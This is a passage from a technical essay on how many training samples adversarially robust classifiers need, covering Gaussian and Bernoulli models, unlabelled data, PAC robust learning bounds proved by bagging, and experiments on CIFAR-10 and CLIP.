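A classifier that always answers +1 has a robust error of 1/2, so a learner with this few samples does essentially no better than one that ignores its data. When σ is proportional to d^(1/4), σ² is proportional to √d, so the two bounds grow at the same rate apart from the logarithm.

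### An example with 10,000 coordinates

The constants in these theorems are loose, but we can calculate the errors of the averaging method directly. Let d = 10,000, σ = 6 and ε = 0.5, and let every coordinate of θ be +1 or −1. The noise in each coordinate is then six times the signal and twelve times the adversary's change.

With one sample, the weights are mostly noise. But for a new input from the +1 class, the signal adds an average of 1 per coordinate to the weighted sum, or 10,000 in total, while the noise terms have random signs and largely cancel. The sum of the noise terms has a standard deviation of only about 3,650, so the weighted sum is positive 99.7% of the time.

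An adversary who knows the weights can move each coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight. These changes don't cancel, so they reduce the sum by ε times the total size of the weights. The average size of a weight is about 4.9, so the reduction is about 24,000, which almost always makes the sum negative.

| Labelled samples | Error on unaltered inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | over 99.9% |
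| 4 | below 0.00001% | 92% |
| 9 | practically zero | 22% |
| 16 | practically zero | 0.6% |

A classifier with θ as its weights would have a robust error of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, so robustness is possible here. The learner fails only because its estimate of θ isn't accurate enough. Fitting noise as if it were signal also made Ranade and Sahai's linear predictor unstable.

Averaging n samples divides the noise in the weights by √n. For large d, the classifier becomes robust once that noise falls to a little over twice the signal, which takes about σ²/5 samples. In this model σ² grows like √d, so the number of samples needed does too. With a hundred million coordinates and σ = 60, one sample gives an ordinary error of 0.3%, but reaching a robust error of 1% takes about 750 samples.

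### Why other methods cannot avoid the cost

The lower bound covers every method because the adversary exploits the uncertainty about θ that remains after the learner has seen the data. After n samples, the learner's best estimate of θ is their average, shrunk towards zero by the factor n/(σ² + n). Given these samples, a new +1 input follows a normal distribution centred on this estimate, and a new −1 input follows one centred on minus the estimate, with the same spread.

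If no coordinate of the estimate is larger than ε, the adversary can subtract the whole estimate from every +1 input and add it to every −1 input. Both distributions are then centred on zero, so no classifier learned from the training samples alone can tell the classes apart, and each is wrong half the time on average.

In the example with a hundred million coordinates, the estimate's coordinates have a standard deviation of about 0.074 after 20 samples. The largest is almost certainly below 0.5, so no method can do noticeably better than guessing. The number of samples needed for a robust error of 1% is therefore between 20 and about 750. With 10,000 coordinates and σ = 6, some coordinate of the estimate will almost certainly exceed 0.5 after a single sample, so the argument doesn't rule out any sample size. The theorem shows how the requirement grows, but it doesn't give a useful number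 for a dataset like CIFAR-10, whose images have only 3,072 coordinates.

This attack looks much more like real adversarial examples than the missed peaks in the 2022 proof. It uses one change for all inputs of a class, much as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found single changes that fool a network on most images. The change also works against every learner trained on the same data, because the adversary computes it from the data alone. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that adversarial digits carry over better between networks trained on the same images. The bound also averages over many possible θ, so it doesn't depend on one unlucky choice of θ. But the required number of samples grows only as the square root of the dimension, while the 2022 bound grows exponentially.

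### Black-and-white inputs

The second model approximates images in which nearly every pixel is black or white, as in MNIST. In this *Bernoulli model*, the centre θ is a list of +1s and −1s, and so is every input x. Each coordinate of x agrees with the centre of its class with probability 1/2 + τ. As before, one sample is enough to reach an ordinary error of 1% if τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4).

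With 10,000 coordinates again and τ = 0.1, each coordinate agrees with the centre 60% of the time. The one-sample linear classifier misclassifies about one in 30,000 inputs, but an adversary with ε = 0.1 makes it fail almost every time. Here too, linear classifiers need on the order of √d samples, up to a logarithmic factor, to resist changes about as large as τ. More samples don't help a linear classifier once ε is well above 0.2, because even one that uses θ itself fails there.

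A nonlinear step solves the problem by rounding every coordinate to +1 or −1, whichever is nearer, before the one-sample classifier is applied. An adversary with ε below 1 can turn a 1 into 0.01, but rounding turns it back into 1. The robust error then equals the ordinary error, so one sample is enough for both.

So two kinds of data can be equally easy for ordinary classification and still differ by a factor of about √d in the number of samples needed for robust classification. Part of that difference depends on whether the classifier has a suitable design, which people can choose before they collect any data.

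### Experiments on three image collections

To test whether real images behave like this, Schmidt and colleagues trained convolutional networks on increasingly large subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They used ordinary training and adversarial training at several strengths, and recorded the best accuracy any of these achieved for each subset size and attack size. On all three datasets, networks needed many more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it without an attack. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before accuracy under attack did.

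The experiments also supported the prediction about rounding. For MNIST, a fixed layer that computes ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)) for each pixel x replaced the network's first layer. This layer removes small changes to nearly black or nearly white pixels. Networks with it needed significantly fewer images to become robust. At ε = 0.1, it made a network nearly as robust as the best published ones, with no other change to the network's design or training. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, the layer made no significant difference.

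The clearest sign of a data shortage also came from CIFAR-10. A large network with adversarial training classified the training images almost perfectly, even under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and only 47% with one, so it was robust mainly around the images it had trained on.

This evidence shows only that one method of seeking robustness, adversarial training, had too little data on CIFAR-10. Most unstable networks, however, come from standard training, and the fourth premise is that too few samples cause their instability. Schmidt and colleagues make a weaker claim than that premise, suggesting that the larger sample requirement is at least part of why robust classifiers are hard to train.

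### Inputs without labels

In 2019, several groups asked whether the extra samples need labels. They don't in the Gaussian model. The one-sample classifier in the example with 10,000 coordinates is fragile under attack but labels 99.7% of unaltered inputs correctly, so it has about a 95% chance of labelling 16 new inputs without a mistake. In *self-training*, we then average those inputs using the classifier's labels, and the result is just as robust as if a person had labelled them.

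Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) proved in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* that one labelled sample and on the order of ε²√d unlabelled ones are enough for a robust error of 1%, under the same conditions as the upper bound for labelled data. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, by Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), rescaled the model so that ordinary accuracy takes n₀ labelled samples, where n₀ can be any number. When k = ε²√(d/n₀) is large, 4kn₀ labelled samples are enough for a robust error of 0.1%, and so are n₀ labelled samples with 288kn₀ unlabelled ones. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reached a similar conclusion for Gaussian data.

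These results show that the two kinds of sample bound differ in what the learner lacks. In the 2022 theorem, the learner has too few target values, and an input without its value gives no information about where a peak might be. In the Gaussian model, the learner can guess the labels well from the start but has too few inputs, each of which gives a little more information about θ.

Carmon and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-10. They took 500,000 unlabelled images from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset, labelled them with a standard network, and then robustly trained a new network on these and the 50,000 original images. Attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

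| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, labelled images only | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training, 500,000 extra images | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Standard self-training, the same extra images | 96.4% | 0% |

The first two rows support the idea that robust training had too little data. The last row counts against the fourth premise, because a network given standard training on eleven times as many images had the best ordinary accuracy but no robustness.

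The labels on the extra images mattered little. Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from 531,000 extra SVHN images, and training on them still raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, Uesato and colleagues reached 32.5% accuracy under attack. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised this to 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when all the images were labelled.

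The extra images have to be relevant. Both groups took theirs from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 comes from, and Carmon and colleagues used a classifier to select suitable ones. They also showed that in the Gaussian model, if only a share α of the unlabelled inputs belongs to the two classes and the rest are pure noise, the number of relevant inputs needed grows by a factor of 1/α.

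### Classes that lie far apart

The two clouds in the Gaussian model overlap, so even the best classifier makes some errors, and an adversary increases them. In the example with 10,000 coordinates, the lowest possible ordinary error is about 10⁻⁶² and the lowest possible robust error is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. Both are too small to observe, but their ratio is enormous. A general version of the Gaussian result, by Dan and colleagues, ties the sample gap to this ratio. The image classes that Yang and colleagues measured don't overlap, which raises the question of whether the gap remains when the lowest possible robust error is zero.

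Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, studied two classes separated by a flat boundary, with every point at least as far from the boundary as the adversary can move it. They found that robust learning can still need more samples than ordinary learning. For every learning method, there is a distribution of this kind on which its expected robust error after n samples is at least a constant times d/n, where d is the dimension of the data. The ordinary error of a standard method, which places the boundary as far as possible from both classes, is at most a constant times ρ²/n, where ρ is the diameter of the data divided by the distance from the best boundary to the nearest point. This ratio need not grow with d.

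To see why, suppose the classes lie on either side of a straight corridor exactly 2r wide. Any boundary inside the corridor classifies the unaltered points correctly, but only the centre line is at least r away from both walls. To find it, the learner needs samples very close to the walls, and it needs more of them as the number of dimensions grows.

A wider corridor leaves room for error. Bhattacharjee and colleagues adapted the *perceptron*, one of the oldest learning algorithms, to this case. It goes through the training examples one at a time:

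1. Find the allowed change that most reduces the classifier's score for the correct label.
2. If the classifier gets the altered input wrong, multiply that input by its label and add it to the weights.

The expected robust error is then at most a constant times ρᵣ²/n, where ρᵣ is defined like ρ but with every point replaced by all of its altered versions. If the distance from the boundary to the nearest altered version is one twentieth of the diameter of the set of all altered versions, this bound is on the order of 400/n, regardless of the number of dimensions.

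This is encouraging for images but not conclusive. Yang and colleagues found that the perturbations in the usual attack are small compared with the distance between CIFAR-10 classes. However, the theorem requires a flat boundary between classes, and no flat boundary in pixel space comes close to separating photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend the upper bound to kernel methods, where the boundary is flat only after the inputs are transformed. That bound is useful only if the transformed classes are separated by a wide margin.

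The kind of attack also matters, as does the limit on the classifier's weights. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) calculates how much an attack adds to the *Rademacher complexity* of linear classifiers with limited weights. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels, and it appears in many guarantees about error on new data. If the adversary may change every coordinate by up to ε and the sum of the squared weights is limited, the attack adds a term proportional to ε√(d/n). If the sum of the absolute weights is limited instead, the factor √d disappears. This agrees with the Gaussian example, where the adversary reduced the weighted sum by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

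### When more samples do not help

In the Gaussian model, standard training becomes robust once it has enough samples, because the classifier given by θ is both accurate and robust. This follows from assuming that every coordinate is equally noisy. Suppose instead that there are only two coordinates, with different noise levels. In the +1 class, the first has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. The −1 class is the mirror image.

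The most accurate classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. Its ordinary error is 8%. But if an adversary can move the input by a straight-line distance of 0.5, its error rises to 98%, because it relies heavily on a coordinate that a small change can reverse. The most robust classifier has weights in a ratio of about 5 to 1. Its error is 15% without an attack and 31% with one. With unlimited data, a learner that minimizes only ordinary error would arrive at the most accurate classifier, despite its fragility.

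In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified transformer. The network trains on many classification tasks of this type, then receives labelled examples of a new task in its input and must classify an altered input without changing its weights. After adversarial training, a deep enough network approaches the lowest possible robust error on the new task as the number of examples grows, even though the examples are unaltered. After standard training, it does not, no matter how many tasks and examples it gets. Kumano also finds that robust prediction takes more examples than ordinary prediction, so too few samples and the wrong training goal can both cause instability in the same model.

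*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) keeps the Gaussian inputs but allows any labels. Its algorithm does nearly as well as the best classifier for which the share of inputs within a distance r of the decision boundary is at most Kr. The running time is roughly d to the power K²/ε⁴, where ε is now the permitted excess error, and this nearly matches the time for ordinary learning. The number of samples can't exceed the running time, so it is also at most a power of d. But for K = 1 and ε = 0.1, that power is on the order of 10,000, so the guarantee has no practical use.

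Unlike the 2022 theorem, models like these connect the number of samples directly to robust error. They also reproduce several features of real adversarial examples, but their answers depend on the assumed distribution. Schmidt and colleagues point out that their lower bound might not apply to photographs, either because real images have less noise relative to their signal or because a good algorithm already incorporates some information about the right θ, for instance through a convolutional network design. Nobody has measured a σ for photographs that would show whether the bound applies. A learner that can't assume a particular distribution needs a guarantee that holds for all distributions, and the number of extra samples needed for robustness then depends on the class of classifiers.

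## The samples needed for robust learning under any distribution

*Probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning is the standard framework for guarantees that hold under every distribution. The learner receives m labelled examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a classifier with error at most ε. The robust version replaces ordinary error with robust error and also gives the learner the perturbation set of every input.

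No learner can guarantee a small error for every labelling rule, so the guarantee is relative to a class H of classifiers, such as all those a given network architecture can compute. In the *realizable* setting, H contains a classifier with zero robust error. In the *agnostic* setting, H may not contain one, and the learner only has to achieve a robust error within ε of the lowest in H.

For ordinary error, the number of samples depends on H through its *VC dimension* d, the size of the largest set of points that H can label in every possible way. (So d no longer stands for the number of inputs, and ε no longer stands for the size of an attack.) Consider the classifiers on a line that answer +1 to the right of some threshold and −1 to the left. Their VC dimension is 1, because no threshold gives +1 to the left one of two points and −1 to the right one. Linear classifiers with n inputs have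 VC dimension n + 1. Up to constant factors, ordinary learning takes

$$\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\ \text{samples (realizable)}, \qquad \frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{samples (agnostic)},$$

and no method can guarantee success under every distribution with fewer. In the realizable setting, a learner that picks any member of H that fits all the training examples needs only slightly more.

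The natural robust counterpart of empirical risk minimization is *robust empirical risk minimization* (RERM), which picks the member of H with the fewest robust errors on the training examples. Adversarial training is a practical approximation of RERM.

### A class in which no single member is a safe choice

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proved that RERM and every other *proper* learner, meaning one that must output a member of H, can fail even when the VC dimension is 1.

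Their construction for 1,000 samples starts with 3,000 inputs that are far enough apart for their perturbation sets not to overlap. For each set of 1,000 of these inputs, H contains one classifier, which outputs −1 at one hidden point in the perturbation set of each chosen input and +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers share a hidden point. H has VC dimension 1 because it can't label any two points in all four ways. Two hidden points of the same classifier always get the same label, and two hidden points of different classifiers never both get −1.

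Suppose that only 2,000 of the 3,000 inputs ever occur, all equally often and all with the label +1. One classifier in H has its hidden points next to the 1,000 inputs that never occur, so its robust error is zero. But a learner with 1,000 samples sees at most 1,000 of the inputs that occur, and it cannot tell which of the 2,000 or more unseen inputs also occur. A proper learner must choose a classifier with 1,000 hidden points. Even if it picks one whose hidden points are all next to unseen inputs, on average at least half of those points will be next to inputs that occur, so its expected robust error is at least 1/4.

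The same construction works for any number of samples. Montasser and colleagues combine the classes for all sample sizes into one class that still has VC dimension 1, and no number of samples is enough for a proper learner to learn that class robustly.

In the example, every classifier in H labels all the unaltered inputs correctly, so ordinary learning needs no samples. RERM achieves zero robust error on the training examples but fails on new inputs. The CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues was similarly robust mainly around its training images, but the resemblance may be superficial. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any class of practical networks has this problem.

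A learner that may output something outside H can solve the problem easily by taking a majority vote of any three different classifiers from H. No two classifiers in H share a hidden point, so at most one of the three outputs −1 at any input. The majority vote is therefore +1 everywhere and has zero robust error. It is not in H, because every classifier in H has 1,000 hidden points.

### The exponential bound of 2019

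Montasser and colleagues also proved that an *improper* learner, which may output such a vote, can robustly learn every class with a finite VC dimension. Their learner runs RERM on many small subsets of the training data and combines the resulting classifiers by boosting, which focuses each new round on the altered inputs that earlier classifiers got wrong. It stops when the vote is robustly right on every training example. Because each classifier depends on only a few examples, a small part of the data determines the vote. The other examples serve as a test, and a vote that is robustly right on them probably has a small robust error.

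The size of that small part depends on the *dual VC dimension* d\*, which is the largest number of classifiers in H for which every combination of answers occurs at some input. Up to logarithmic factors, the resulting sample bound is d·d\*/ε. For linear classifiers d\* is about as large as d, but for some classes it is 2^(d+1) − 1. With d = 20, that makes the bound about 2.1 million times as large as the one for ordinary learning.

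This result left open whether robust learning can require exponentially more samples or whether a better proof would give a smaller bound. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) proves a bound on robust error that grows only linearly with d. However, its learner also receives the unlabeled test inputs, and the paper compares the learner's error with a more restrictive notion of the best possible robust error.

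### Bagging removes the exponential

In August 2026, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that the exponential is unnecessary in the original setting. His method combines RERM with *bagging*, a technique that the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Given n training examples, it repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random number t between n/4 and n − 1, and keep only the first t examples.
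2. Draw t times from these examples at random, putting each one back after it is drawn, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Run RERM on the result.

The procedure repeats on the order of d\* + ln(1/δ) times, and then the classifiers vote. In the realizable setting, the vote's robust error is at most a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/n, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The vote works because an altered input has to fool at least half of the voters instead of just one classifier. An adversary facing a single classifier can inspect it and pick the worst change to each input. In the class with hidden points, the adversary always finds the hidden point this way, whichever classifier the learner chose.

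Montasser's proof starts with a vote among the classifiers that RERM would produce from all possible training samples. The most damaging change to an input x then depends only on x and the distribution, not on any particular sample, so we can fix in advance a rule that replaces each x with its most damaging altered version φ(x). On these altered inputs, each RERM classifier is an ordinary classifier from a class of VC dimension at most d, and it fits all of its training examples. Ordinary learning theory then implies that it rarely errs on new altered inputs. Few inputs can therefore have an altered version that fools half of the classifiers. The rest of the proof shows that resampling one training set is a good enough substitute for drawing many.

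Robust learning can also require far more computation than ordinary learning. Montasser also proved that for every d and every number of samples, there are classes for which any learner that runs RERM fewer than d\* = 2^(d+1) − 1 times can fail, meaning that its robust error exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. For d = 20, a learner can therefore need over two million runs, however much data it has. In ordinary learning, running the non-robust method three times and taking a vote is enough to achieve the best rate.

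This limit applies to learners that know the class only through the classifiers that RERM returns. In the proof's construction, if RERM returns fewer than d\* classifiers, there are two inputs that none of them can distinguish. The true classifier labels one input +1 and the other −1, so the learner has to guess which is which. Montasser notes that d\* is much smaller for many natural classes. For example, it equals d for linear classifiers and is at most a power of d for networks whose neurons output only two values.

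### The same rates as ordinary learning

A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, covered both settings with one bound. If R\* is the lowest robust error in H, their learner's robust error after m samples is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

$$R^* + C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(d+\ln(1/\delta))}{m}} + \frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}\right),$$

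where C is a constant that depends on neither the class nor the perturbation sets. When R\* is zero, the square root disappears and the excess error shrinks like 1/m. Otherwise it eventually shrinks like 1/√m. Both rates match those of ordinary learning up to a constant factor. No better rate can hold for all perturbation sets, because one possible choice allows the adversary no changes at all, which is ordinary learning. (Montasser's agnostic bound is slightly weaker, with extra logarithmic factors.)

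The two papers proved the realizable result independently and in different ways. This gives some reassurance that the result is correct, since both are recent preprints that other mathematicians have had little time to check. Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof of it is also short enough to follow in full.

Their learner runs RERM on every subset of the training data and takes a majority vote of the 2^m resulting classifiers. They call this *binomial bagging*, because choosing a subset amounts to tossing a coin for each example to decide whether to keep it. The full vote is impossible to compute for realistic m, but a random selection of subsets is enough, and the number needed depends mainly on d\*.

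### Counting the errors of the vote

The proof uses a *leave-one-out* test. For each of the m examples, we remove it, form the vote from the others, and check whether the vote gets any altered version of the removed input wrong. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that, if some member of H is robustly right on all m examples, the vote fails at most 60d of these tests.

Let q be the number of failed tests. For each failed test, we fix one altered input that the vote misclassifies and call it the *witness* for that example. The proof has two steps.

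When an example's test failed, the vote among classifiers from the subsets that omit it was wrong at the example's witness, so at least half of those classifiers are wrong there. Half of the 2^m subsets omit the example, so at least a quarter of all 2^m classifiers are wrong at its witness. The same holds for each of the q witnesses, so the classifiers are wrong at an average of at least q/4 witnesses.

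It follows that at least one sixteenth of the classifiers are wrong at q/5 witnesses or more. If the share were smaller, then even with these classifiers wrong at all q witnesses and the others wrong at almost q/5, the average would be below

$$\frac{1}{16}\,q+\frac{15}{16}\cdot\frac{q}{5}=\frac{q}{4}.$$

**Few subsets can produce the same errors.** Each classifier is right at some witnesses and wrong at others, which gives it an error pattern. There are 2^q conceivable patterns, but a class of VC dimension d can produce only a small share of them when q is much larger than d. By a standard result called Sauer's lemma, it produces at most (eq/d)^d, where e is about 2.718. At least 2^m/16 subsets lead to patterns with q/5 errors or more, so some pattern with that many errors must come from at least

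$$\frac{2^m}{16\,(eq/d)^d}$$

different subsets.

But if a subset contains an example, RERM makes its classifier right at every altered version of that example, including the witness. Every subset that leads to this pattern must therefore leave out all the examples at whose witnesses the pattern has errors. There are at least q/5 such examples, so at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets qualify. Comparing the two counts gives

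$$2^{q/5} \le 16\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^{d}.$$

The left side grows exponentially with q, while the right side grows only like a power of q, so the inequality fails when q is large. At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16 × 163^d, which is smaller for every d of at least 1. Hence q is below 60d. For large d, the constant 60 is larger than necessary, since the inequality holds only up to about q = 33d.

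The examples are independent draws from one distribution, so the removed example can serve as a new test example for the vote trained on the other m − 1. The expected robust error of that vote is therefore at most 60d/m, which is 1% when d = 10 and m = 60,000. Hanneke and Shaeiri turn this bound on the average into one that holds with high probability by training votes on many initial segments of the data and combining them in a second vote.

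The proof doesn't depend on the size or shape of the perturbation sets, because it needs only one witness per failed test. The agnostic setting needs a different argument, since RERM may then be wrong on its training examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri compute the fraction of classifiers that output 1 at each input, and use a separate part of the data to choose the fraction required for a final output of 1.

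### Why the bound on uniform error still holds

For a network with 15 inputs and seven layers, the 2022 theorem requires up to 10¹⁶⁰ samples, while the 2026 results require a few billion. By a standard result, ReLU networks with W weights and L layers have a VC dimension d of at most the order of WL ln W. With W = 11,116 and L = 7, this is about 725,000 if we ignore the unknown constant. If some network in the class has zero robust error, the bound 60d/m then falls to 1% when the number of samples m is about 4 billion. This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the weights, whereas the 2022 bound raises the steepness they allow to the fifteenth power.

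The theorems are compatible because they set different requirements for the learner. In the earlier example with ten input variables and a million samples, the target has a single pyramid of height 1 in a cell with sides of 1/4. This becomes a classification problem if an input is labelled +1 when the target exceeds 1/2 there, and −1 otherwise. The inputs labelled +1 form a cube with sides of 1/8. A learner that always answers −1 is wrong throughout this cube, so it fails the uniform test completely. But a uniformly random input has only about a one-in-a-billion chance of lying in the cube, and this probability is the learner's robust error.

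The true rule has about 350 times the robust error of the learner that missed the peak. An adversary that can change every coordinate by up to 0.05 can move any input near the cube into it, where the true rule gives the other label, and can move most inputs in the cube out of it. This affects about one random input in three million.

Robust error counts a change of label within a perturbation set as a mistake, even if the true label changes there. A target with zero robust error therefore has no hidden peak within the perturbation set of a typical input. It may have peaks elsewhere, but missing them does not affect the robust error, whereas uniform error takes every peak into account.

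Each sample also gives the learner more information, because in the realizable robust setting an image's label holds throughout a known perturbation set. Finally, the PAC guarantee allows errors on a fraction ε of the inputs, so the learner may miss a peak that few inputs can reach.

### Distributions for which robustness does cost more

Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem compares the numbers of samples that robust and ordinary learning need to guarantee success under every distribution. A particular distribution can be much easier, so the new theorems need not conflict with the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, in which robust learning takes many more samples than ordinary learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri call the contrast with that model striking.

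In the example with 10,000 coordinates, linear classifiers through the origin have VC dimension 10,000. Guaranteeing 1% error under every distribution takes on the order of a million samples, with or without an adversary. On the Gaussian data, one sample is enough for an ordinary error below 1%, and 16 are enough for a robust error below 1%. Robust learning needs more samples here because the distribution makes ordinary learning exceptionally easy and robust learning slightly less so.

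The same explanation applies to the separated classes that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied. The distance between the classes makes ordinary error shrink faster with more samples, but robust error may shrink no faster than the general rate for linear classifiers.

Robustness can also make learning easier. Montasser and colleagues give an extreme example where H contains every possible classifier and the adversary may replace any input with any other. If there are infinitely many inputs, ordinary learning is impossible because H has infinite VC dimension. But only the two constant classifiers, which give every input the same label, can have zero robust error, and one example is enough to tell which is right. The exact number of samples needed for a given class and kind of perturbation is still an open problem.

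### Accurate but unstable networks

The 2026 theorems show that if H contains a robust classifier, the number of samples that guarantees ordinary accuracy under every distribution also guarantees robust accuracy, up to a constant factor. This refutes, in the distribution-free setting, the claim that robustness inherently takes more data than accuracy. One could otherwise use that claim to defend the fourth premise, that too few samples make trained networks unstable.

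This doesn't prove that the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 are enough to learn a robust classifier. Networks reach good ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 with far fewer images than the general theory requires, but the theorems don't imply that robust learning allows the same reduction in sample size, and in the Gaussian model it doesn't.

The guarantee also covers only a vote of robustly trained classifiers. Adversarial training outputs a single network, which makes it a proper learner, so it could fail as in the example of the class with hidden points. For digital images, though, enough data would solve this problem. Montasser cites a result of Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour that when each perturbation set has at most k members, a single run of RERM succeeds with on the order of d·ln(k)/ε samples, up to logarithmic factors. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image may change by up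 to eight steps in either direction, k is at most 17^3072 and ln k is at most about 8,700. A single network might therefore need thousands of times as many samples as a vote. For some classes, proper learners can't avoid a factor on the order of ln k, but nobody has shown that this is true for neural networks.

None of these theorems gives a guarantee for standard training, because it ignores the perturbation sets. Voting doesn't fix this. When Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve maxout networks with standard training, robustness barely improved. The counting proof requires each classifier to be right on every perturbed version of its own training examples, and these networks were not. So a standard network may be unstable because of how it was trained, even when there is enough data for a robust vote.

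Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether a vote of adversarially trained networks would be more robust on new images and would reduce *robust overfitting*, in which further adversarial training lowers robustness on new images. The theorems don't settle this because they assume exact RERM, which adversarial training only approximates. For some classes, an exact solution may be computationally infeasible.

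### The guarantee for networks of realistic size

For networks of the size that people use, the guarantee is far too weak to certify anything. Take a ReLU network with 10 million weights and 20 layers, which is moderate for an image classifier. Ignoring constants again, its VC dimension is on the order of

$$10^{7}\times 20\times \ln(10^{7}) \approx 3\times 10^{9}.$$

Reaching a robust error of 10% then takes about 30 billion samples if the constant in the sample bound is 1, and about 2 trillion if it is 60. CIFAR-10, by comparison, has 50,000 training images. For a ReLU network with a trillion weights and 100 layers, the same calculation gives about 3 × 10¹⁶ samples even with a constant of 1.

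A better proof of robustness could not reduce these numbers by much, because ordinary accuracy under any distribution requires a similar number of samples. The network described earlier has only about 300,000 parameters, but it can assign any labels to 100,000 images, so its VC dimension is at least 100,000. Any much stronger guarantee has to use specific properties of the data or the training method.

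## What happens when networks are trained on more data

If too few samples make trained networks unstable, as the fourth premise claims, then more training data should make them more stable. Whether more data helps depends on the training method, so the results for standard and adversarial training have to be considered separately.

The usual measure is *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. An attack of size 4/255 can change each colour value of each pixel by up to 4 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

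### Standard training on 400 million images

CLIP, OpenAI's image-text model, was trained on 400 million captioned images. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest match. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, tested it on ImageNet and 13 other image collections. Without an attack, it classified 74.9% of ImageNet images and 95.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under attack at 2/255, its accuracy was 0.0% on both and averaged 0.0% over the 13 other collections.

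RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks. When these attacks can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, the accuracy of a network with standard training on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 falls from 94.78% to 0.0%. CLIP's accuracy would also be zero at that size, since the attacks could still use the smaller changes that already reduce it to zero. This test therefore detects no benefit from training CLIP on 8,000 times as many images.

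Two networks that both score zero under an attack could still differ at smaller perturbations. But *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compared CLIP with standard ImageNet classifiers under common attacks and found that CLIP was more vulnerable. In *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), changes with a straight-line length of 0.5 cut CLIP's average accuracy from 70.3% to 4.0%. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a typical CLIP input, that changes each value by about a third of one step on the 0–255 colour scale. These tests don't prove that more data makes a network worse, because CLIP was at a disadvantage: it hadn't been trained on their particular classes.

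In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from images of random noise, adjusted each one until CLIP matched it strongly with a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom", and estimated how many dimensions the resulting images fill. The estimate was more than 135,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one kind of scene. A meaningless string of letters gave the same result as "a photo of a bedroom". The starting noise already varies in every dimension, so the estimate mainly suggests that the search can succeed without changing the noise very much. A standard CIFAR-10 network behaves similarly, so CLIP's extra training data made little difference in this respect too.

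### Visible changes, and the effect of size

We can't see a trend when every network scores zero. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) instead tested 36 vision models on visibly altered pictures, with shifted colours, for example, or patterns laid over the object. The models' training sets range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The researchers measured how often an alteration made a model misclassify a picture it had got right before.

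On average, this failure rate fell by 3.2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in data and by 13.4 points with each tenfold increase in the number of weights. But larger models usually get more data, so each figure partly includes the effect of the other factor. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of data shrank to 0.46 points, while the effect of size fell only to 12.5. By that fit, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images at a fixed model size would lower the failure rate by only about 2 points.

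The second decimal of this fit may not mean much, because the 36 models also differ in design, training goal and data quality. Among CLIP models of the same design, those trained on more data were almost always more robust. DINOv2-G, which was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as much data nearly matched it. None of these tests involved a search for the worst small perturbation, so they concern a milder form of instability than adversarial examples.

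### Two passes of adversarial training

Schlarmann and colleagues also showed that CLIP can be made partly robust with little additional training. For each ImageNet picture, their method searches for the change of up to 4/255 that moves CLIP's internal description furthest from that of the original picture. It then adjusts the weights to bring the two descriptions closer together. The method uses no labels, and two passes through ImageNet's 1.2 million training images took about 0.2% of the computing used to train CLIP originally.

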